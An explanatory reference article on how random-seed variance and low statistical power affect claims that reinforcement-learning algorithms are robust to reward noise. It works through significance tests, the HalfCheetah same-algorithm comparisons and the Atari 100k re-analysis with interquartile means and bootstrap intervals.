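# Seed variance and statistical power in claims about robustness to reward noise

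## How robustness to reward noise is tested, and why identical runs differ

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. In practice the reward is often wrong because sensors drift, human raters disagree, and automatic checkers pass some bad language model answers and fail some good ones. Such error is called reward noise, whether it adds to the true reward or replaces it. Many researchers have studied how much reward noise a learning algorithm can tolerate.

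In experiments on robustness to reward noise, two training runs with the same algorithm, settings and reward can perform very differently just because they started from different random seeds. With three to ten runs per condition, researchers can therefore mistake this variation for an effect of reward noise, or miss a real effect.

### The standard experiment

The experimenter picks a task with a trustworthy reward, usually a simulated task, and trains an agent only on a corrupted version of that reward. The experimenter then scores the agent with the true reward, repeats this at higher noise rates, and plots score against noise rate. The degradation is the loss in score relative to training on clean reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) uses this method on four simulated robots and two classic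 balancing tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) gives a typical curve for CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. Q-learning, a simple learner, averaged 170.0 steps at a noise rate of 0.1, 134.9 at 0.3 and 56.6 at 0.7.

Scoring with the true reward is essential because an agent can become very good at earning a wrong one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Llama language models that earned high reward while training on corrupted answer keys but then did poorly on new problems.

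Most studies use one of three kinds of noise. Suppose the true reward for a step is 1.

- Additive Gaussian noise adds a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the agent receives something between 0.6 and 1.4 about two times in three.
- Replacement by a uniform draw discards the true reward with a fixed probability and substitutes a number from a range, every value being equally likely. With probability 0.3 and a range of −1 to 1, the agent receives the true 1 on seven steps in ten and a random number on the other three.
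- Flips follow a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that each reward level turns into each other level. With two levels, +1 and −1, two error rates are enough: e₊, the chance that a true +1 arrives as −1, and e₋, the chance of the reverse.

*Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) used Gaussian and uniform noise, both with settings up to 0.4. Wang and colleagues introduced reward flips, and Chen and colleagues extended them to continuous rewards by dividing the reward range into intervals and randomly moving rewards from one interval to another.

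These kinds of noise affect the average reward differently. Gaussian noise leaves it at 1. Uniform replacement on −1 to 1 shrinks it to 0.7 in the example, but a better action still receives more reward on average. Flips can make the average negative. CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step, so with flips to −1 the average is 1 − 2e₊, which is 0.4 if e₊ is 0.3 and −0.4 if e₊ is 0.7. In the second case, an agent that maximises the reward it receives should drop the pole at once, and more data won't change that.

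Some language-model studies use another kind of noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* selects a fraction of the training problems, samples 96 model responses to each, and replaces the correct answer with the most common wrong one. The error is then the same every time the problem comes up, whereas errors drawn at random at each step partly cancel out. A noise rate of 30% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of, and a claim of robustness to one kind of noise does not carry over to another.

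The number of runs per point on these curves also varies. Wang and colleagues trained three agents per setting unless they said otherwise. Romoff and colleagues trained ten for simulated robots and three for Atari games, and Chen and colleagues trained fifty or twenty, depending on the noise.

### What a seed controls

Computers normally produce random numbers by computing a sequence that looks random from a starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, and in this sense the randomness of a learning system is deterministic, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out. "Ten seeds" means ten independent training runs of one setup.

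Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list what random numbers determine in training: the neural network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions, any randomness in the environment, and the minibatches (small random samples of past experience) on which the network trains. They also list the arithmetic of the graphics processor (GPU), which by default can round slightly differently between runs even with the same seed. They built a version of deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm for Atari games, in which they could fix all these sources of variation, and trained it on the game Breakout. Then they let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each.

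| Source left free | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |

(The environment row comes from a variant of the game that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, so its mean is not comparable with the rest.)

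The five runs in the GPU row had the same initial weights, exploratory actions and game, and differed only in rounding. They behaved almost identically for tens of thousands of steps, until two actions had nearly equal estimated values and a rounding error changed which one an agent chose. That agent then saw different screens, stored different experience and trained on it, which changed its later choices and, in turn, its later experience. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. It affects RL especially strongly because the agent's own behaviour produces its training data.

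Ordinary neural-network training on a fixed dataset has a milder form of the problem. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. RL training may stay sensitive for longer. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers restored a language model's training run to its exact state at step 150 and changed only the randomness of the answers it sampled afterwards. The continuations still came to differ in how the models reported their own failures. This result concerns behaviour rather than task score, so it bears on degradation only indirectly, but it shows that runs can start to diverge well into training.

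Five runs are too few to rank the sources of variance in the Breakout table or to conclude that initial weights matter most. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from five runs is about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate (this reference's own calculation). Nagarajan and colleagues also found no significant difference between the spread from initial weights and the spread from exploration.

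Other evidence suggests that lucky or unlucky starting weights don't explain why runs differ. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained pairs of agents that shared their initial weights and first experiences but nothing else. The scores within a pair hardly correlated. Both results can hold if any single source of randomness is enough to make runs diverge. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found this pattern in image classification, where, after full-length training, varying one source of randomness alone produced as much variance as varying all three.

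Researchers often train the clean and noisy conditions on the same seeds and compare them pair by pair, to reduce the number of runs they need. Pairing makes the comparison more precise only to the extent that runs with a shared seed end up with correlated scores. The two conditions receive different rewards from the first steps, so the correlation may be slight and has to be measured.

The spread is also often lopsided. Bjorck and colleagues trained 40 agents on each of five control tasks. On one, in which a simulated figure learns to walk, most runs ended close together, but a few collapsed. These had learned nothing by the halfway point, and most never did. A three-seed study of that task may include no collapsed run, or one that greatly lowers the average. Bjorck and colleagues traced much of the problem to unstable network outputs, and a few fixes cut the average standard deviation across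 21 tasks by a factor of more than three. Seed variance therefore depends on the implementation and the task, so an estimate from one study is an unreliable guide to another.

### One trained agent also scores differently each time

A trained agent's measured score depends on which test episodes it plays. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained ten agents for each pairing of three algorithms with five Atari games, and had every agent play 100 test episodes. In one group, all ten agents had similar score distributions, so scores from only a few episodes each would have made the seeds look different when they hardly were. On Q*bert, one algorithm's scores clustered around two separate values, and the reported mean fell between them, among the scores the agents achieved least often.

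Bjorck and colleagues separate the two kinds of randomness. If R runs each play S episodes, the variance of the overall mean is

A/R + E/(R × S)

where A is the variance between trained agents and E the variance between episodes of one agent. More episodes shrink only the term with E. More seeds shrink both. How much E matters depends on the task. From their estimates, this reference calculates that with ten episodes per agent, evaluation noise made up 0.2% of the variance of a single run's score on the walking task (1,922.1 ÷ 10, against 80,002.6 between agents) but 33% on a reaching task (176,211.9 ÷ 10, against 35,231.7). With one episode per agent the reaching figure would be 83%.

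The number of seeds needed also depends on how each run is summarized. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 60 agents on a grid-world task and replayed every saved agent three times with its weights frozen. Using the final success rate, about ten paired seeds per arm could detect a gap of 10 percentage points. Many papers instead report a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent "acquired" the task, which was 76% evaluation noise in this study and would need about a hundred seeds to detect the same gap.

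Confusing these spreads leads to false confidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL on language models, warns that only the spread between independent runs can justify a seed count. The spread between checkpoints of one run, or between test prompts, measures something else. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives, with three seeds each, on a measure it calls behavioural dependence. Every run showed a statistically significant effect against its own controls, yet for one objective the effects differed in sign across seeds (+0.046, −0.070 and +0.110). A test within one run therefore supports a conclusion about that trained model but provides very little evidence about the reward used to train it.

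### Five scores per arm

A hypothetical experiment introduces the statistical terms. Five agents train on clean reward and five on reward with 30% noise. Each agent then plays enough test episodes to make evaluation noise negligible.

| Arm | True-reward scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 112, 95, 104, 118, 71 | 100 | 18.4 | 8.2 |
| 30% noise | 101, 84, 108, 92, 65 | 90 | 16.7 | 7.4 |

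The standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary. For the clean arm, the squared distances from the mean add up to 1,350; dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) and taking the square root gives 18.4. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Adding seeds shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged. Papers print either one after a "±" sign, and with five runs the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error.

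The measured degradation is 10 points, or 10%. Its standard error, which combines those of the two arms, is √(8.2² + 7.4²), or about 11.1 points. A 95% confidence interval is computed so that it covers the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Here it extends 2.31 standard errors either way, from a gain of 16 points to a loss of 36, with the multiplier allowing for the small sample. These ten runs are therefore compatible with noise that improves performance a little or reduces it by about a third.

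A test on such data can produce a false positive, concluding that noise matters when it does not, or a false negative, failing to detect real harm. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false positive. Statistical power is the probability of avoiding a false negative for an effect of a stated size. If the true loss were 10 points and the true standard deviation 17.5, five seeds per arm would detect the loss about 13% of the time (this reference's own calculation, for a two-sided t-test). Studies that did detect it would exaggerate it, because with this much spread only a measured difference of about 25 points reaches significance. The number of seeds needed rises steeply as effects shrink. *What Broke & Why* estimates that supporting a claim of a 2-point gain takes about 99 seeds per arm when runs have a standard deviation of 5 points.

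Some researchers choose their seed count by checking how much confidence intervals narrow as they add seeds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) did this for *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe RL. Their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that, and they settled on ten. This is better than guessing, but the slowdown comes mostly from the formula for the interval. A 95% interval for a mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way at three seeds, 1.2 at five and 0.7 at ten, whatever effect one is looking for. The method shows when adding seeds no longer narrows the interval much, but whether the interval is narrow enough depends on the size of the performance loss one wants to detect.

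### Tolerance, correction and harm

The word "robust" covers claims that need different evidence. One is that an algorithm tolerates noise, meaning that it does nearly as well when trained on corrupted reward as on clean reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* makes this kind of claim, reporting that Qwen language models generalise even after training on almost completely corrupted answer keys. Testing it means comparing clean and noisy arms of the same algorithm against a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would still count as robust, fixed before the results are in. The whole confidence interval for the loss must then fall below the margin. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because a test with 13% power to detect a 10% loss will usually miss it.

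A claim that noise does harm compares the same two arms, but the interval must exclude zero. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that language-model accuracy falls steadily as wrong labels replace right ones, by 11.4% on the AIME mathematics test when every label is wrong, and that even 20–30% noise measurably lowers accuracy. The losses at low noise rates need checking first, because seed variance can most easily produce a small apparent loss. The interval should also allow for a gain, since Chen and colleagues noticed that mild noise seemed to help one standard algorithm on a hopping robot. In the invented example, the interval from −16 to 36 does not establish harm, because it includes zero, or tolerance, because it extends beyond the 10-point margin.

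A third claim is that a corrected method beats an uncorrected one under noise. One well-known correction is Wang and colleagues' surrogate reward, which inverts the confusion matrix to recover the true reward on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to an automatic judge of whether a software agent has finished its task. In tests of this third claim, both arms train on noisy reward, and the comparison does not use the clean score.

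*Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) tests algorithms on a simulated running task with 30% of rewards replaced by uniform draws. A standard algorithm averaged 804.6, with a standard deviation of 136.6, and the best corrected variant averaged 854.4, a gain of well under half a standard deviation. The worst case improved much more, from 383.1 to 633.5. That may be the more interesting result if collapsed runs are the problem, but the worst case is also the statistic that a single seed can change most. The comparison doesn't show how much the noise had lowered scores to begin with, so a correction could score higher and still leave most of the damage in place, or fail to score higher because there was little damage to repair.

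To settle that, a study needs a clean arm as well as the two noisy ones. Wang and colleagues trained on true, noisy and surrogate rewards, so their design can address all three claims. But with three runs in most arms, it has the power to detect only very large differences.

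## Half-Cheetah: identical algorithms that tested as different

Researchers studying reward noise don't know the true degradation, so they can't check whether a measured loss is genuine. Comparing an algorithm with itself avoids this problem because the true difference is zero, so any measured difference comes from the seeds. Researchers have tried this on HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated robot with two legs that earns reward for running forward.

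### Ten runs split in two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten HalfCheetah agents with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The runs used the same hyperparameters (settings such as network size) and differed only in their seeds. Henderson and colleagues split the runs into two groups of five, averaged the learning curves within each group, and reported t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The t value is the difference between two means divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of a t at least that far from zero if there were no true difference.

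These figures are most likely averages of t-tests run at many points in training. They can't come from one test on the ten final scores, because with five runs per group, t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002 (this reference's own calculation). Henderson and colleagues describe an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution". *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, reports the same two numbers. It also reports a comparison on another robot, Hopper, with t = −0.13 and p = 0.23, but a single test with t so close to zero has a p-value of about 0.9 at any sample size. Averaging explains the mismatch, because t-values of opposite sign cancel and p-values, which are never negative, do not.

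An average of p-values is not a p-value, and its meaning depends on how closely related the points on the learning curve are. If the points were independent and there was no true difference, the average would be close to 0.5. If they all carried the same information, it would behave like the result of a single test. Learning curves are closer to the second case, because an agent that is ahead at one iteration is usually still ahead at the next, so many small p-values along the curve may all come from the same chance difference.

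Counting the points as separate observations would be worse. If 100 scores from one run have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, they carry only as much information as 100/(1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent scores. A test that treated all 100 as independent would make the standard error about 9.5 times too small and turn an unremarkable t of 1 into 9.5. Something like this may have happened here, since Islam and colleagues ran at least one of their other tests on individual episodes.

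Ten runs divide into two groups of five in 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split has a probability of 1 in 126, or 0.8%. A p-value of 0.0016 must therefore rest on further assumptions about the scores, which is another reason for caution. The experiment shows that two five-run averages of the same algorithm can look like results from different algorithms, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The same procedure on Hopper gave no significant difference (t = 2.22, p = 0.18).

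A safer method is to reduce each run to one number before testing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, averages the checkpoints within each seed before comparing the seeds.

### One algorithm under two names

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared "Algo1" with "Algo2" on HalfCheetah, using five seeds each. They scored each run by its average over the last 100 test episodes. Algo1 looked better, and two tests supported this. Welch's t-test gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap test put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points. Colas and colleagues then revealed that both were the same implementation of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for robot control, so the true difference was zero.

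The error was about 910 points at the middle of the interval, about a quarter of the 3,690 points that ten DDPG runs averaged elsewhere in the paper (this reference's own calculation). If one arm had been labeled "30% noise", readers would have seen a statistically significant degradation of about 25%.

The runs within each arm also happened to have unusually similar results. A gap of 910 points with p = 0.031 implies a standard deviation of roughly 550 (again this reference's calculation), about half the 1,086 found in those ten runs. Tomilin and colleagues had the same problem in their safe-RL benchmark. On two tasks, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs had similar results by chance.

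Colas and colleagues estimated how often such errors occur by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant and testing for a difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%.

*GEP-PG* (2018) reports a similar check with 40 DDPG runs, split 1,000 times into two groups of 20. On HalfCheetah, neither a t-test nor a bootstrap test found a significant difference in any split. That is suspiciously few, because a test at the 5% level should flag about 50 of 1,000 random splits. More seeds shrink the gaps between groups running the same algorithm, but they don't push the false-positive rate below the level the researcher chose.

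### How the two tests work

A second example from Colas and colleagues shows why the choice of test matters. It compares two versions of DDPG that do differ. One explores by randomly perturbing its actions, the other by perturbing its network's parameters. Neither method perturbs the reward. Five runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, respectively.

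Welch's t-test proceeds as follows; the intermediate figures are this reference's own calculation.

1. Subtract the means: 4,905 − 3,523 = 1,382.
2. Combine the standard errors: √(1,341²/5 + 990²/5) = 745.
3. Divide: t = 1,382/745 = 1.85.
4. Compute the degrees of freedom, which measure how well the data pin down the spread. With n runs in each arm and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, they equal (n − 1)(s₁² + s₂²)²/(s₁⁴ + s₂⁴), here 7.4.
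5. Look up the value that t must exceed. For 7.4 degrees of freedom and a 5% false-positive risk it is 2.34, so the difference is not significant (p = 0.10).

Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's t-test does not assume that both arms have the same standard deviation. This suits reward-noise studies because noise may widen the spread between runs as well as lower their mean.

The bootstrap test replaces the formula with resampling.

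1. Draw five scores at random from the first arm's five, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some scores appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the second arm.
2. Record the difference between the two new means.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences. The range that remains is the 95% interval.
5. Call the difference significant if zero lies outside the interval.

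On the same ten scores, this test found a significant difference. A larger sample of ten runs each supported that result, with means of 3,690 and 5,323 and a significant difference on both tests. The reported p-value for Welch's test is 0.0037, though the printed means and standard deviations give about 0.011. *GEP-PG* also reports a significant advantage for parameter perturbation, with 20 runs each.

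The bootstrap test was correct here, but it is also easier to pass than a t-test. Resampling five scores understates their spread by a factor of √(4/5), and the method does not account for uncertainty in that estimate. A difference of about 1.75 standard errors is therefore enough to pass, whereas a t-test with five runs per arm requires about 2.31. This lower threshold increases both true and false positives.

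### Six tests compared

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests by simulation. They drew thousands of pairs of samples from bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and from real training runs. The share of significant results gave the false-positive rate when there was no true difference between the arms, and the power when they added a known difference.

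The middle columns below show their power figures for bell-shaped scores and a true difference of one standard deviation. The Mann–Whitney test compares the ranks of the scores rather than their values. The last column is this reference's approximation, the probability that t with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom is further from zero than 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n).

| Runs per arm | Power: Welch | Power: Mann–Whitney | Power: bootstrap | False positives: bootstrap |
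|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 0% | 41% | 18% |
| 5 | 27% | 21% | 46% | 12% |
| 10 | 55% | 51% | 65% | 8% |
| 20 | 86% | 86% | 89% | 6% |

The bootstrap's advantage at three and five runs comes largely from requiring less evidence to call a difference significant. With three runs per group, Mann–Whitney has exactly zero power at the 0.05 level, because six scores split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, which makes the smallest possible two-sided p-value 0.1. A three-seed study that uses this test therefore can't find a significant loss, however large the loss is.

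Skewed scores make every test less reliable. When at least one arm was skewed, the t-test and Welch's test gave false positives up to about 10% of the time, even in large samples. The rank tests did worse when one arm was skewed and the other symmetric, and adding runs increased their error. Rank tests compare medians reliably only if the score distributions in both arms have the same shape. Reward noise could easily break that condition, for example by making a few runs collapse while leaving most unharmed.

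The real data were 192 HalfCheetah runs each of soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed DDPG (TD3), two widely used control algorithms. SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations. Colas and colleagues conclude that detecting this difference with 80% power takes 10 to 15 runs per arm for tests of the mean and 15 to 20 for tests of the median. But the columns of their table seem to be swapped, because with two runs per arm it shows zero power for the t-tests and some power for the rank tests, which can have none with so few runs. If so, Welch's test has about 30% power at five runs per arm, 78% at 15 and 84% at 20, and the estimate of 15 to 20 runs applies to tests of the mean.

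They recommend Welch's test, with a stricter significance level such as 1% when the distribution is in doubt. They advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs per arm (their 2018 paper set the limit at 20) or the permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the runs' labels, with fewer than ten. With five runs per arm, the 1% level lowers the power to detect a difference of one standard deviation from about 28% to 10% (this reference's own calculation, for the ordinary t-test).

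They also offer a rule for comparing whole learning curves. Suppose a researcher declares a difference if more than 50 of the last 100 evaluation points are significant. At the 5% level, five points are false positives on average, however strongly the points are correlated. More than 50 can therefore be false in at most one experiment in 10, and testing each point at 2.5% lowers that limit to one in 20.

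*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) instead recommends bootstrap methods as the default for most comparisons, because they assume little about the distribution. The disagreement hardly matters for studies with three to ten seeds, since Patterson and colleagues also found that the bootstrap fails with too few runs. In their example, about 5% of runs of a deep Q-learning agent collapsed on a simple navigation task, so a sample of ten runs had about a 60% chance of containing no collapsed run. For one such sample, four kinds of interval, including the bootstrap's, missed the true mean. The sample Bernstein interval, which assumes very little about the distribution, covered it only because it is extremely wide. With that interval, Patterson and colleagues needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between two algorithms that the bootstrap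 detected with 30.

### What this means for a five-seed noise study

Suppose reward noise has no effect and a study compares two arms of five DDPG seeds each, with a mean score of 3,690 and a standard deviation of 1,086. The gap between the arms' average scores then has a standard deviation of 1,086 × √(2/5), or 687 points, which is 19% of the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the noisy arm will look at least 10% worse in about 30% of such studies and at least 10% better in another 30%. It will look at least 20% worse in about one study in seven (this reference's own calculation). Most of these gaps would fail a significance test, but a reader who sees only the two average curves could not tell.

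Rare collapses add to the problem. If 5% of runs collapse with or without noise, about one comparison in six will have a collapsed run in the noisy arm and none in the clean arm. Reporting only the best runs would hide these chance differences, along with any real tendency of noise to cause collapses. Henderson and colleagues found this practice in two of the seven papers whose run counts they listed.

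Testing several noise rates protects against false conclusions less than it seems to. Twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, addresses this but reduces power. But the noise rates in one study usually share a single clean arm. Five lucky seeds in that arm will make every noise rate appear harmful, and five unlucky ones will make every rate appear harmless or even helpful. Agreement across noise rates therefore partly reflects their shared clean runs. A loss that grows steadily with the noise rate is better evidence, because a lucky clean arm shifts all the comparisons by the same amount and can't by itself produce that trend.

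Researchers can measure this risk in their own setup by training twice as many clean runs as they plan to use per arm and repeatedly splitting them at random into two halves, as Colas and colleagues did. The gaps between the halves show how large a performance drop seed variance alone can produce. If the drop in the noisy arm is no larger than many of those gaps, the study has little evidence that reward noise caused it.

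## Atari 100k: published rankings re-examined with interquartile means and intervals

The HalfCheetah experiments compared algorithms on one task, but many RL papers rank algorithms by a single score that summarises a suite of tasks. A reward-noise study can compare its clean and noisy arms in the same way. Atari 100k, a widely used suite, has 26 games and limits an agent to 100,000 actions in each, about two hours of play. Researchers put the games on a common scale with the human-normalised score, which is 0 for random play and 1 for an average human. They usually report the median of the 26 game averages, because one very high score can dominate the mean.

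Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested how reliable such medians are. Most earlier results on this suite came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms (DER, OTR, CURL, SPR and DrQ) and DrQ(ε), a variant of DrQ with standard exploration settings, 100 times each on every game, for 15,600 runs in all. They scored each trained agent over 100 episodes, then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see which medians a smaller study could have reported.

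### How far the medians moved

With five runs per game, the 95% interval for DrQ(ε)'s gain over DER was 0.01 to 0.21, and the interval for SPR's gain over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18. These intervals are wide for algorithms whose published medians ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that medians on this suite need 50 to 100 runs per game, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers assumed were enough.

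Small samples also bias the median. SPR's median was on average about 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100, which is over a third of its 0.08 lead over DrQ(ε). Chance errors change which games are in the middle of the ranking, so they don't average out as they would in a mean. The size and direction of the bias differ between algorithms, so giving both algorithms the same number of runs doesn't remove it from the comparison.

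One test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* closely resembles a noise study. It compares SPR with a copy whose scores were raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% gain with the median took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% gain took 100. The paper also reports that two identical agents could still differ by 20% with 100 runs, so even 100 may be too few for a 10% effect. The interquartile mean (IQM), the mean of the middle half of all the scores, needed far fewer runs.

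The next table compares published medians with results from the 100 runs. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) lists the medians, and *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) reports the results from the 100 runs alongside its own.

| Algorithm | Published median | Median, 100 runs | IQM, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
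| CURL | 0.175 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| DrQ | 0.268 | 0.313 | 0.280 |
| SPR | 0.415 | 0.396 | 0.337 |

The 100-run figures for DrQ are probably for DrQ(ε), because the gap to SPR (0.083) matches the one Agarwal and colleagues report for that variant. The ranking also depends on the summary statistic. IRIS, Micheli and colleagues' agent, has a lower median than SPR's, at under 0.3, but a much higher IQM, at 0.50.

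### Rankings that changed

CURL's median fell by almost half, although its published figure came from 20 runs, more than any of the others. The main cause was that this figure used the best of ten evaluations during training. *CURL* (2020) reported a median of 17.5% of human performance, against 16.1% for DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result, and when they scored both at the end of training, DER was again ahead. They found a similar problem with SUNRISE, whose developers had picked the best of eight hyperparameter settings separately for each game.

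Taking a maximum can also hide degradation. If ten evaluations are normally distributed and vary independently around a steady mean, the best one is on average 1.54 standard deviations above that mean (this reference's own calculation). Suppose reward noise makes training less stable, so that the standard deviation between evaluations is 10 points in the noisy arm and 5 in the clean arm. Taking the best of ten evaluations then adds about 15 points to the noisy arm's score and 8 to the clean arm's, which would hide a true loss of 7 or 8 points.

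The order of DER and OTR also became uncertain. OTR had the higher published median (0.204 against 0.161), but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. However, Agarwal and colleagues had to write their own versions of both algorithms and changed one of DER's settings, so their result does not apply exactly to the DER of the original paper.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also re-examined results on other suites, using runs that other researchers supplied. On 55 Atari games with much longer training, the intervals for Munchausen-IQN and Rainbow overlapped heavily, although "Munchausen Reinforcement Learning" had claimed a higher median for Munchausen-IQN. On six control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games, UCB-DrAC had a 40–50% chance of beating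 PLR, the method it was said to improve on.

Such a percentage is the chance that one run of the new algorithm beats one run of the old on a randomly chosen task. It is easy to misread as the chance that the improvement is real. Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, a blog post about the work, describe some Procgen improvements as only 50–70% likely and suggest that they could be spurious. But a genuine improvement of 0.36 standard deviations on every task would give 60% (this reference's own calculation, for bell-shaped scores). Judging whether an improvement is real requires the interval around the percentage.

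### The tools on a small example

Google Research's *rliable*, a free software library, computes the measures that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. The invented study below has four tasks and three seeds per arm. Each score is a fraction of the average clean score for its task.

| Task | Clean arm | Noisy arm | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 | 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 5% |
| B | 0.80, 1.00, 1.20 | 0.75, 0.95, 1.00 | 10% |
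| C | 0.90, 0.95, 1.15 | 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 | 0% |
| D | 0.70, 1.10, 1.20 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 | 50% |

- The IQM pools an arm's 12 scores, drops the lowest three and the highest three, and averages the other six. It is 1.01 for the clean arm and 0.91 for the noisy arm, a loss of 0.10. The ordinary means are 1.00 and 0.84, a loss of 0.16.
- A performance profile is a curve that gives, for every threshold, the share of runs scoring above it. At 0.9 the profile is 75% for the clean arm and 50% for the noisy arm. At 0.5 it is 100% and 92%, because one noisy run on task D scored only 0.10.
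- The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target, here 1.0, with runs above the target counting as zero. It is 0.06 for the clean arm and 0.18 for the noisy arm. The clean arm has a gap even though its mean is exactly 1, because its good runs cannot offset its bad ones.
- The probability of improvement compares every clean run with every noisy run on the same task and counts a tie as half a win. Clean runs win 7 of the 9 comparisons on task A, 6.5 on B, 4.5 on C and 8 on D. The average is 72%. This measure ignores the size of each win, so tiny but consistent losses can produce a high figure.

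A stratified bootstrap gives an interval for any of these measures. It works like the bootstrap test on the HalfCheetah scores, except that each task's three scores are drawn only from that task's own runs. One possible draw for the noisy arm is 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 on task A; 0.75, 0.75, 0.95 on B; 0.85, 0.85, 1.15 on C; and 0.10, 0.60, 0.60 on D. Its IQM is 0.85. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), which also has three runs per game, uses 50,000 resamples. For the mean loss of 16%, the interval runs from about 4% to 29% (this reference's own calculation, using a bell-curve approximation and keeping the clean averages fixed).

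### Why pooling narrows the interval

Three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores, as Agarwal and Castro point out. If single runs have standard deviation σ on every game, the average over M games with N runs each has a standard error of σ/√(MN). Chance errors on different games partly cancel out, so the standard error over 26 games is about five times (√26) smaller than for one game with the same number of runs.

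If single runs have a standard deviation of 30% of the clean score and each arm has three seeds, the 95% interval for the average degradation over 26 games extends about 9.5 percentage points either way. For one game it extends about 68 points (this reference's own calculation, from the t distribution). A study can therefore show that average degradation is small but leave the degradation on any single game almost unknown. A 50% loss on one game would raise the average loss by less than 2 points.

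Running more seeds narrows the interval for a single task, but sometimes slowly. With 20 seeds, Tomilin and colleagues still had intervals of about 30% of the mean on their hardest safe-RL tasks, because agents occasionally failed to learn.

The pooled interval also treats the games as fixed, so it describes how much the result would vary if someone trained new agents on the same 26 games. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games to estimate how much a result depends on the choice of games, which gave much wider intervals.

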